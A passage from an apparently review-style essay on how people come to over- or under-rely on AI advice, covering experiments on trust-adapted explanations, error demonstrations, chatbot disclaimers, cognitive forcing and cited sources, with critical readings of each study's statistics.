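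Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the assistance to each person's current trust. When trust was below 5, the system gave reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, the system also gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13 to 31% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance by 10 to 23% when trust was high. Final decisions improved in both cases. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse.

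Making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second delay with a message saying that the AI was thinking did not get people to reconsider good advice.

The approach also worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, in a test with 30 people in each group:

| | Same assistance throughout | Assistance adapted to trust |
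| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final decisions correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Both kinds of mistake became less common, but this does not show that users got better at judging particular answers. A shift in their criterion for accepting answers could not reduce both kinds within a single group of decisions, but these reductions occurred in two different groups. Making distrustful users more willing to accept answers and trusting users more willing to reject them would produce both. That would still be useful, as it corrects both extreme distrust and extreme trust.

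It would be hard to do the same in an ordinary chatbot, because in the study participants rated their trust after every problem and immediately learned who had been right. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, their best method correlated with the ratings at only about 0.5 and was poor at identifying moments of low or high trust. The adapted assistance also affected later trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups weren't strictly comparable.

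### From raw failures to prebunking

None of these experiments tested inoculation. Some participants were told after each answer whether it was right, but none were taught why the system had failed or how to recognise similar failures. In McGuire's terms, they got the threat without the rebuttal. The experiments show the risk of letting users see failures without explanation, but they don't establish that a demonstration with an explanation would have the same effect.

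An explained demonstration might do better, because it can show a novice an error they would have missed and connect it to a particular kind of question, so that they have less reason to doubt everything else. In the booster experiments by Maertens and colleagues, a second explanation preserved the effect of a prebunking video better than a second warning did. But users may start to distrust a system before they understand its errors. In *To Err Is AI!*, an exercise meant to improve reliance reduced it instead, and He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) suspected that early exposure to the system's weaknesses was the cause.

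A demonstration also differs from ordinary use in how the failures are chosen. Someone who asks a chatbot five questions of their own and gets three wrong answers learns something about how often it is wrong. When a teacher presents three answers picked for being wrong, students can learn what the errors look like, but they have no reason to change their estimate of the error rate. They may change it anyway, especially if the failures are vivid and come before any other experience of the system.

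Nourani, King and Ragan propose showing experts a mixture of right and wrong results when they first use a system, so that they don't start with an unrepresentative sample by chance. For novices, the researchers recommend pointing out the errors and explaining them. Also telling people the actual error rate would directly address the problem of selected examples. But the researchers didn't test these ideas, and a mixture that matched a good chatbot's error rate would contain very few failures to learn from.

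## Two experiments that demonstrated a model's errors and then measured reliance

Anyone designing a demonstration of a model's errors has to decide how many failures and how many successes to include. Two experiments are directly relevant to this choice. In one, people looked for the mistakes of a program that detects fake hotel reviews. In the other, participants watched a diagram generator fail at one of three rates. Both experiments measured reliance within the same session, so the results can't show whether any effect lasts.

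### Debugging a fake-review detector

He and colleagues, who had collected their data by 2022, used a text classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model. Participants read a hotel review and judged whether the writer had really stayed at the hotel. They then saw the classifier's prediction, with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted, and gave a final answer. Participants also had written guidelines, for example that fake reviews tend to contain more superlatives.

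Everyone judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten. In each batch of ten, the classifier was right about eight. Participants didn't know this, and they got no feedback on their answers in these batches. The middle eight reviews were used for training. A control group of 57 people judged them like all the others, while 177 people did a debugging exercise. They corrected any highlight that seemed misleading and decided whether the classifier's verdict was right. They then saw whether it was, and which highlights they should have changed. In one case, the classifier had treated the word "hotel" as a sign of a fake review, although it is usually neutral.

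In principle this is decent prebunking, since the wrong verdicts supply the threat and the feedback supplies some explanation. But the feedback explained the role of single words and didn't describe a failure pattern, meaning a kind of review that the classifier often gets wrong. Because He and colleagues also chose at random which verdicts would be wrong, participants may have had little to learn beyond comparing the highlights with the guidelines.

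These are the results for the 177 people who did the exercise:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Final answers that agreed with the classifier | 68% | 66% |
| Switched to the classifier's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the classifier was right (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Held firm when the classifier was wrong (RSR) | 64% | 61% |

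People made less use of good advice and resisted bad advice no better. Before the exercise, they gave in to right advice 38% of the time and to wrong advice 36% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. Afterwards, the figures were 30% and 39%. This is slightly worse than blanket distrust, which would have made them reject more of the wrong advice too. That comparison is shaky because each batch contained only two wrong verdicts, and RSR counts them only if the person's own first answer was right.

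### How firm the result is

The master's thesis behind He and colleagues' paper gives the clearest statistics. Only the fall in accuracy was significant (p = 0.004, against a threshold of 0.017 that allows for testing three hypotheses). The fall in RAIR missed the threshold (p = 0.039), and the change in RSR was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.528). (An expanded version of He and colleagues' paper gives p = 0.998 for accuracy, which looks alarming but is consistent with the thesis if the authors used a one-sided test for improvement.)

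These tests compare people with their own earlier performance, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the control group. When He and colleagues compared the changes across all the groups, they found no significant differences, though they had chosen the sample size to detect a moderate effect and could have missed a small one. They also don't give before-and-after figures for the control group, so we can't rule out that everyone got worse.

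Tiredness might be one reason this happened. The session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30, and participants rated the exercise as mentally demanding. Correcting an AI system's errors has also backfired in other research. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions, requiring people to correct flagged errors made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People in the hotel experiment switched to the classifier's answer less often, so the burden of correction doesn't explain their behaviour in the same way, but it may still have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

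He et al. offer a different explanation, that users formed a bad first impression of the AI. They varied the order of the eight examples. One group saw the wrong verdicts first, another saw the right ones first, and a third saw them in random order. RAIR fell most in the group that saw the wrong verdicts first, from 43% to 29%, a significant drop (p = 0.010).

However, this group had started out higher than the others, before anyone had seen the exercise. Its results afterwards were almost the same as those of all the debugging groups together:

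| After the exercise | Wrong verdicts first | All debugging groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that were correct | 63% | 63% |
| Final answers that agreed with the classifier | 66% | 66% |
| Switched after disagreeing | 29% | 28% |
| RAIR | 29% | 30% |
| RSR | 61% | 61% |

The order of the examples seems to have made no difference to how people ended up using the classifier. The steeper fall probably reflects an unusually high starting point. He and colleagues also counted the people who matched or beat the classifier in the last batch without simply following it. They found 14 among the 60 who saw right verdicts first, nine among the 58 who saw wrong ones first, and 11 among the 57 in the control group. These differences could easily be due to chance. Avoiding a bad first impression may still be sensible, given how the insect experts reacted to 21 wrong labels in a row, but this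 experiment gives little support for doing so.

### A lesson that was wrong half the time

Four of the eight verdicts in the exercise were wrong, an error rate of 50%, compared with 20% on the reviews in the test. He and colleagues did this on purpose. They wanted to encourage a critical attitude without revealing the classifier's real accuracy, because knowing it could have affected reliance. But people who see eight verdicts and learn which ones were right will form some impression of the classifier's accuracy, and the exercise made it look less accurate than it was.

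The false error rate in the exercise seems more likely to have left people's existing distrust of the classifier uncorrected than to have taught them to distrust it. After each batch of ten reviews, participants guessed how many of the classifier's verdicts had been right. Across the debugging groups in He and colleagues' data, the average guess was 6.0 before the exercise and 5.9 after it, when the true number was eight both times. People already thought the classifier was wrong about 40% of the time, so a lesson in which it was wrong half the time gave them no reason to change their minds. A lesson with the true rate might have corrected them.

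It would have been a valuable correction. Someone who simply followed the classifier would have got 80% of the reviews right, while participants averaged 64%. He and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own competence, but on average they didn't. They guessed that they had given 6.6 correct final answers in the first batch and 6.4 in the second, which is close to the truth. Their mistake was about the classifier. (The least accurate quarter of participants had the lowest opinion of it, at 4.7 out of ten. He and colleagues take this as a sign that underestimating the system causes poor decisions. But people without feedback may judge a system by how often it agrees with them, and a poor judge of reviews will disagree with a good classifier more often.)

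Whether a lesson about errors helps may therefore depend on what people believe beforehand. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions, advice from an AI system and, in some groups, a tutorial. The tutorial showed people that the advice could be wrong, gave them the correct answers and explained their own mistakes. Afterwards, people who had overrated their own performance relied on the system more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and did significantly worse. The researchers suspect that the second group realised how good they were and then began to feel superior to the AI.

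A half-wrong lesson can also do harm without changing people's stated estimates. Psychologists who study visual search, such as the screening of luggage or X-rays, have long known that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of these experiments, found that how common targets are shifts people's response criterion, or how readily they report a target, but has no consistent effect on how well they tell targets from non-targets. Feedback after every item makes the shift larger. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, reports that the effects of prevalence and feedback can persist into later decisions.

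If AI errors work like targets, the hotel experiment's design was likely to produce this problem. Errors were common in the lesson, and people got feedback on every item. Errors then became rare and the feedback stopped, so people had no signal to adjust back. This account predicts that RAIR would fall and RSR would rise. RAIR did fall, but the results showed no rise in RSR. Noise in RSR could be hiding one, so the explanation remains open.

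The possible harm can be calculated with the signal detection model from the first section, where the example user had a d′ of 1.03. If half of the answers in the lesson are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this user's best criterion is c = 0, which means rejecting about 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. If the user keeps this criterion in real use, where 20 answers in 100 are wrong, they catch about 14 of the 20 errors but reject 24 of the 80 right answers. They therefore handle only 70 answers correctly, compared with 80 if they had accepted everything. The user adapted perfectly to the lesson, but its error rate was much higher than the error rate in real use.

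### Bidding for a diagram generator

He and colleagues used only one proportion of errors, so their experiment can't show how much the proportion matters. Jacy Reese Anthis, Hannah Cha and colleagues varied it in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, published in April 2026. Their participants, 577 American adults, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch of the diagram and a prompt that another person had supposedly written, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. A summary at the end stated the percentage of errors.

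Participants then saw a series of new sketches and could bid to use the tool on each one. They won $0.50 if the tool produced the right diagram. For each sketch, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what an attempt seems to be worth, because a lower bid doesn't reduce the price and risks missing an attempt worth more than it costs.

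For someone who doesn't mind risk, an attempt is worth the chance of success times $0.50. Dividing a bid by $0.50 therefore gives the success rate that it implies:

| Failures seen in ten | Bid that matches the success rate seen | Average bid | Success rate implied by the average bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

Bids moved in the right direction, and Anthis and colleagues report that both steps were significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.028, apparently in one-sided tests). But going from one failure to five lowered bids by only six cents, less than a third of the 20-cent drop that the demonstration implied.

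All three averages were also too low, most of all among people who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten. Part of the reason is that participants had to write their own prompts, and they may have doubted that these would work as well as the ones in the demonstration. They didn't see their results until the end, so they couldn't check. Dislike of risk would also lower the bids.

People's doubts about their own prompting don't explain why the bids were so similar, though. If people thought their own prompts would succeed 60% as often as the ones they had seen, they would bid $0.27 after one failure, which matches the actual average. But they would bid $0.21 after three failures and $0.15 after five, well below what people actually bid.

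Participants may already have had firm opinions about AI. Someone who had previously seen a tool succeed on nine of 23 tasks, and then counted the ten in the demonstration as well, would bid almost exactly the three averages. If so, people gave the demonstration some weight, but gave their earlier impressions more than twice as much. Three averages are far too few to confirm this. Careless bidding could have a similar effect, because bids ran from nothing to just under 50 cents, and people who pick something near the middle pull every average towards $0.25. Participants also had little incentive to be careful. If the prices were spread evenly between zero and 50 cents, someone who bid $0.27 for an attempt worth $0.45 would lose only about three cents per sketch on average.

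If ten vivid examples and an explicit percentage change people's behaviour this little, a demonstration that shows too many failures may do only limited harm. Showing the right proportion may also do little to correct someone who starts out with the wrong idea of how often the model fails.

### Which failures people saw

Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because failing at something simple makes a tool look unpredictable. The average bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.161). But an exploratory analysis found a difference among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Those who had seen five failures on simple diagrams bid clearly less than those who had seen five on complex ones.

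The researchers suggest that a mismatch with human ability matters less when people can see clearly where a tool fails, and both patterns in this experiment were easy to spot. *Human Learning about AI* (2024), by Raphaël Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss, found a stronger role for difficulty, showing that people expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find hard. Participants relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance on maths problems, although it was no guide at all, and they kept some of this mistaken belief even after seeing many results. The findings are compatible, since Raux and Dreyfuss measured predictions, and the difficulty of the failed tasks in the diagram experiment also affected people's stated expectations of AI more clearly than their bids.

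This matters for the choice of examples. People often show that chatbots are fallible by having one fail at something trivial, such as counting the letters in a word. Current models prove famous theorems and still make odd mistakes, but people who judge AI by human standards may conclude that a system that can't count letters can't do anything harder.

We can't tell from the bids whether people learned where the tool fails, because the main comparisons average over all the new sketches. Someone who saw the tool succeed on the five simplest diagrams and fail on the five most complex might learn that pattern. They should then bid nearly $0.50 for simple sketches and nothing for complex ones, which averages about $0.25 over an even mix. If they learned only that the tool fails half the time, they should bid $0.25 for every sketch, and the average would be the same. People also bid before the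 tool produced anything, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they would have accepted a wrong diagram.

### How many failures, and among how many successes

The simplest way to avoid a false impression is to show failures at the rate at which they really occur. For a good system, that soon becomes impractical:

| Real error rate | Examples needed, on average, to include three failures | Chance that eight random examples include no failure |
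| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 15 | 17% |
| 5% | 60 | 66% |
| 2% | 150 | 85% |

He and colleagues used a classifier that failed often enough for a lesson to show its failures at their true rate. With 15 examples instead of eight, three failures would have matched that rate. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, most people who see eight random answers would see no failures and might become more complacent.

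To improve discrimination (d′), a lesson has to show people enough wrong answers and similar-looking right ones for them to learn to tell the two apart. An equal mix is an efficient way to do this. But the lesson also has to convey how rare errors are so that people set their response criterion well, and an equal mix is about the worst choice for that if the system is usually right.

The two jobs don't have to use the same examples. A teacher could select failures and matching successes, say that the selection is not typical, and state the real error rate. Stating the rate may not be enough, because participants in the diagram experiment saw the percentage on the screen and still, judging by their bids, gave it limited weight. A longer run of ordinary answers with feedback, shown after the selected examples, might help more because people would experience the real rate before they start work.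 This is plausible because feedback strengthens the effect of prevalence on the criterion in visual search, but neither experiment tried it.

The two experiments also can't settle how many failures people need to see. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw ten attempts, so people who saw more failures also saw a higher proportion of failures. To separate the effect of number from that of proportion, researchers could show three groups the same three failures among three, 12 or 57 successes, then test everyone on a system that is wrong 5% of the time. If only the proportion matters, the group that saw 57 successes should reject the fewest right answers. If people mainly remember the failures themselves, all three groups should be equally wary, and adding successes would only lengthen the lesson.

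## Written warnings that an AI system makes mistakes

A demonstration of a model's failures takes effort to design and takes up users' time. Chatbot companies usually choose the easier option of printing a sentence near the answers, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In McGuire's terms, this is a bare threat because it warns users that errors happen without giving them an example or explanation to learn from.

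Most of the Berlin trainees who had heard only a warning overlooked the aid's first missed alarm, but the study had no unwarned group to compare them with. Experiments with AI systems have since compared people who read a warning with people who didn't.

### A diagnostic system with one blind spot

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report three experiments in which people played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each image showed tissue with dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. After some practice with feedback, participants classified 60 samples while a fictitious AI system displayed its own verdict above each one. The system was right about 50 samples. The other ten all had the same mix of colours, 40% dark and 60% light, and it got every one of them wrong. (In the second and third experiments,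 the mix was 60% dark and 40% light.)

The researchers then switched the system off, and participants classified 25 more samples alone. Five of these had the mix that the system always got wrong. This phase tested for a second kind of harm, because Vicente and Matute had found in 2023 that people keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it.

The first experiment, with 175 university students, compared two ways of stating the system's reliability. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants instead read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. These are the error rates on the samples that the system got wrong:

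| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

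In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, only one of the comparisons between groups was statistically reliable. In the second half of the AI-assisted samples, students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than students who had read nothing. The three groups didn't differ reliably after the system was off. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't really support the paper's advice to state the error rate instead of the accuracy. Kim and Song tested the same two phrasings in 2020 and 2023 with AI advice on a survival problem. Both phrasings made people accept less advice, and neither worked better than the other.

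The warning seems to have kept students from becoming less cautious over time. Those who had read no warning followed more of the wrong verdicts as the session went on, while those who had read "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as they had begun. The change in the unwarned students looks like the Berlin group's first feedback loop, in which each good result makes people check less.

The warning didn't work by teaching people the error rate. The students who had read nothing followed the system's errors most, but they had the most accurate idea of how often it failed. At the end, they guessed that 22% of the verdicts had been wrong, when 17% had been. The "20% wrong" group guessed 27% and the "80% correct" group guessed 35%.

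The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, produced the best result for warnings in this literature. The general warning cut errors by almost half, and the benefit was about as large after the system was turned off. The third experiment used the same message and task with 243 people, but errors with the AI on fell only from 35% to 32%. With samples of this size, the difference between the two results could be due to chance. An average weighted toward the more precise result gives a reduction of about nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one to 16. The warning probably helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

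Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked without any AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the carry-over into unassisted work, because the unwarned group later did reliably worse than the group that never had the AI, and the warned group didn't. This argument is indirect, because an effect of the warning would show in a comparison of the warned and unwarned groups, and those two didn't differ reliably. The whole session took about 13 minutes, so the experiment shows carry-over lasting minutes at most.

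### When ignoring the AI is the best policy

Warned participants didn't start rejecting good advice. In the first experiment, every group misclassified at most 7% of any kind of sample that the system got right. Taken at face value, the results show that warned participants got better at telling good advice from bad, with no sign that they distrusted the system in general.

The task was too easy to support that conclusion, though. Anyone could see which colour was more common, and people without the AI rarely went wrong. Someone who ignored the system completely and just looked at the tissue would have scored almost perfectly, agreeing with its right verdicts and avoiding nearly all its wrong ones. A customer who asks a chatbot about an airline's policy can't do the same, because ignoring the chatbot leaves them with no answer.

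Participants also differed widely around these averages. In the group that read nothing, the error rate averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. This suggests that many participants almost never followed a wrong verdict, while others followed most of them. A warning may mainly get some of the people who would follow most wrong verdicts to follow almost none.

### Medical students who ignored the advice anyway

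ChatGPT's own disclaimer had no detectable effect in a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students read three cases that the researchers had written to fit either of two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their minds. Students who saw the disclaimer with the feedback changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% among those who didn't see it.

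The title claims more than the evidence supports, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The disclaimer may have halved the odds that a student would change a diagnosis, or more than doubled them. It also had little room to reduce the influence of ChatGPT's advice. In earlier experiments on advice, people moved on average 30% of the way towards an adviser's opinion, but these students moved only 15%. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already near the point where another caution makes no difference.

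Because each case in the trial fitted both diagnoses, neither switching nor holding firm was a sign of misplaced reliance on ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured whether a disclaimer makes people less willing to change their minds, not whether it makes them better calibrated. There was one faint sign of extra thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the disclaimer explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

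### Lower trust, same influence

A longer warning can lower people's trust in AI without protecting them from what it writes. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most of them read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of the text, but some participants were told that a human wrote it. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants said how much they agreed with statements based on the article and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

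In the first experiment, some participants started by reading a 174-word passage about why AI text can be biased or false. The researchers call this a source-focused inoculation because it discredits the author without addressing the arguments. The passage lowered general trust in AI, but the article influenced participants who had read the passage as much as those who hadn't. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect on the article's influence over an effect by nearly six to one. ChatGPT's disclaimer, placed after the article, changed neither trust nor the article's influence.

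One possible explanation is that readers weigh the arguments and pay little attention to who made them, so damaging the author's reputation doesn't change much. In both experiments, the article was about as persuasive with a human name on it as with ChatGPT's.

The second experiment's results are less clear-cut than the paper's summary of them. The article now contained invented experts and statistics, and the passage before it, expanded to 301 words, specifically warned that AI tools invent both. This time the warning showed some sign of protecting readers (*d* = 0.25, p = 0.071), and there was almost no Bayesian evidence against an effect. A debunking message after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and listed criticisms of the theory, had a somewhat larger and statistically reliable effect (*d* = 0.36), but the difference between the two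 treatments was not statistically reliable. Among people who got both, the article had no detectable influence.

The warning about AI in general seems to have had no effect, but the one describing the actual trick may have helped a little, so it would be wrong to conclude that advance warning failed and correction worked. A debunking message also has the advantage that somebody already knows the particular answer is wrong, which chatbot users can't count on.

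Everyone who got a warning also read the misleading article. The control groups read harmless AI-written text without a warning. The experiments therefore can't show whether people who trusted AI less afterward would also have discounted good information.

### A warning beside every answer

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, did test a warning on accurate answers. In January 2024 they showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Six answers were genuine. The researchers had got the model to corrupt six others subtly and six blatantly. For half of the participants, every answer carried a note that it might contain inaccurate information. Everyone rated the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate):

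| | Genuine | Subtly false | Blatantly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

A good warning should produce this pattern. Suspicion alone can widen the gap between average ratings, as the dispute over *Bad News* showed, but it should also have lowered the ratings of genuine answers at least slightly, and those ratings did not change. The effect is small (partial η² of about 0.01). Two thirds of the answers were false, some blatantly so. According to one, the Sun looks neon green from space and space agencies keep this secret.

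In addition, participants only rated the answers and did not use them. On the measures closest to behaviour, the warning made them click "dislike" more often but had no detectable effect on how often they liked or shared an answer.

The note was the same under every answer, so it isn't obvious how it could help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The most likely explanation is that it made them read more carefully. Financial incentives may have improved people's judgement of news in the same way.

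### Forcing people to think first

Users have to remember a warning given at the start until it matters. Designers can instead help users when they read an answer. Research on medical diagnosis supports this approach. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that checklists and pauses at the time of a decision improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about their biases beforehand.

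Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 people and a simulated AI system. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. In one design, people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, and some also saw a note on the system's confidence when that confidence was low.

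The AI's suggestion was wrong in three of the 12 questions. On those three, people using the ordinary designs followed the AI's choice of ingredient 64% of the time and found the right one 8% of the time. People using the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and found the right one 27% of the time. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so forced reflection reduced the harm from wrong advice but left much of it.

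Over all 12 questions, the forcing designs brought no benefit. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% with the ordinary designs. They did much better on the three questions the AI got wrong, but the averages imply that their accuracy on the nine it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. On average, each person gained a little over half a question when the AI was wrong and lost a little under half a question when it was right. With a system that made fewer errors, the loss would have been larger than the gain.

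The more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. For the complete decision, ingredient and replacement together, the improvement on wrong suggestions was reliable only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports an experiment on planning meals for diabetes. People made more accurate decisions when they saw how confident the AI was, but accuracy did not reliably improve when the AI asked them reflective questions or invited their feedback. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

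### Disclaimers against marked uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer directly with two more elaborate aids. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test (the LSAT) and two photographs of jars, in which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers chose good and bad advice about equally often. Some people saw the plain advice. The others saw it in one of three forms:

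- with a disclaimer at the end of every answer, asking them to verify the information
- with highlighting on the words that the model had been least sure of when it generated them
- without the final answer, which people had to work out from the reasoning

On the logic questions, the highlighting and the missing answer made people better at resisting bad advice, but people also appeared to use less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer, the easiest of the three aids to add, reliably improved the researchers' overall measure of appropriate reliance. With it, people resisted more bad advice and used more good advice. On the jars, none of the aids improved appropriate reliance.

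That measure is the share of good advice people accept divided by the share of bad advice they accept, so suspicion alone can raise it. The distrustful user in the first section's table went from accepting 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones to accepting 78% and 40%. This raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.95, although d′ is the same. The disclaimer passes a stricter test, because people accepted more good advice and less bad advice, but only on two logic questions. With three aids and two tasks, one significant result may be due to chance. None of the aids made final answers on the logic questions more accurate.

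In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had decided well. Bo and colleagues also point out that the highlighting shows the model's confidence in each word, which users may easily mistake for the likelihood that each claim is true.

### Sources that people can check

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 308 people. They varied whether a fictitious chatbot's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, a pattern that a general change in suspicion could not produce and that the other aids mostly failed to achieve.

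Blanchard and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to test. In the earlier formula, checking is worthwhile when p × L > k, and a warning is meant to raise the user's estimate of p, the probability of an error. A link instead lowers k, the effort of checking, so it can help even if the user doesn't believe that the system is often wrong.

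But chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say, and in an earlier experiment on AI search, people rarely clicked on the links. Kim and colleagues also found that sources made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask follow-up questions, so even a link that nobody opens could make a wrong answer more convincing.

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent. A chatbot could highlight such contradictions for users who miss them, although Kim and colleagues advise testing this before deployment.

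### How strong the case against general warnings is

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this research in June 2026 and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they considered. They see more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail.

The ranking is plausible, but it rests on few studies. The main evidence on warnings comes from three studies, led by Kıyak, Spearing and Bo. Blanchard and colleagues cite Bo and colleagues' experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is a strange reading, because the disclaimer was the only aid in the experiment that improved appropriate reliance. The review also omits the two most favourable sets of results, from Nahar and colleagues and from Vicente and Matute.

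Its criticism of what studies measure is harder to dispute. It classifies all 18 studies in its table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. None of the experiments on warnings described above recorded whether people checked an answer against another source, and most gave them no other source to check. The sentence under ChatGPT's answers tells people to check important information, but researchers have instead tested whether it makes them change a diagnosis or agree with an article.

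Evidence from outside the laboratory is discouraging but hard to interpret. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving material that AI had made up. Lawyers have had plenty of warnings about fabricated citations, and Blanchard and colleagues take the continuing cases as a sign that awareness isn't enough while checking remains optional or burdensome. But we can't tell from the database how many lawyers checked their citations after hearing about the problem, because fabrications caught before filing never reach a court.

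A company that puts a disclaimer on its product usually also advertises that product as reliable, which may undo the warning. No experiment has tested the two messages together.

### Why some warnings worked

A disclaimer that appears with every answer gives users no information about which answers are wrong. On its own, it can only change how suspicious users are. To get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they have to check the answers and be able to find the errors.

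The results fit this explanation fairly well. Vicente and Matute's participants could see the right diagnosis in the image, so they only needed a reason to look. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the warning lowered ratings of blatant errors more than ratings of subtle ones. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer helped on logic questions, which people can reason through, but not on photographs of jars, where they can only compare the AI's number with their own rough guess. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their readers became more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. The medical students' cases contained no errors to find.

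This explanation was made after the fact and rests on a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. It also doesn't fully account for the Berlin trainees, who had learned to check the readings and still missed the first failure after a warning. Unlike participants in the later experiments, they had other tasks competing for their attention, so knowing how to find an error is apparently not enough for someone who is busy.

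Familiarity with a warning may also weaken its effect. The two experiments that used ChatGPT's current disclaimer word for word both found no effect. Many participants must have seen it before, including those in the groups that weren't shown it during the experiment, so the researchers were testing the effect of seeing it once more.

None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session, and there is good reason to expect the effects to fade. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. A permanent disclaimer on a good chatbot is an extreme case, because the answer above it is nearly always right. Bo and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may suit new users and occasional use best, and that chatbots could vary the wording or show a warning only when errors are particularly likely. Showing warnings selectively would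 also help users see which answers to check, but the system would have to estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

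## Teaching users where a model fails

A general warning applies equally to every answer. A lesson can instead cover the kinds of question a model often gets wrong. For example, an airline might say that its chatbot is reliable on baggage sizes but often muddles refund deadlines. A customer who knows this can check the answers about refunds and accept the rest, which would reduce both overreliance and underreliance. But this only works if the errors follow a pattern that people can recognise, and if people can then do better than the model.

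### Simple and consistent error boundaries

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn a system's failure pattern from experience. They use the term "error boundary" for the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

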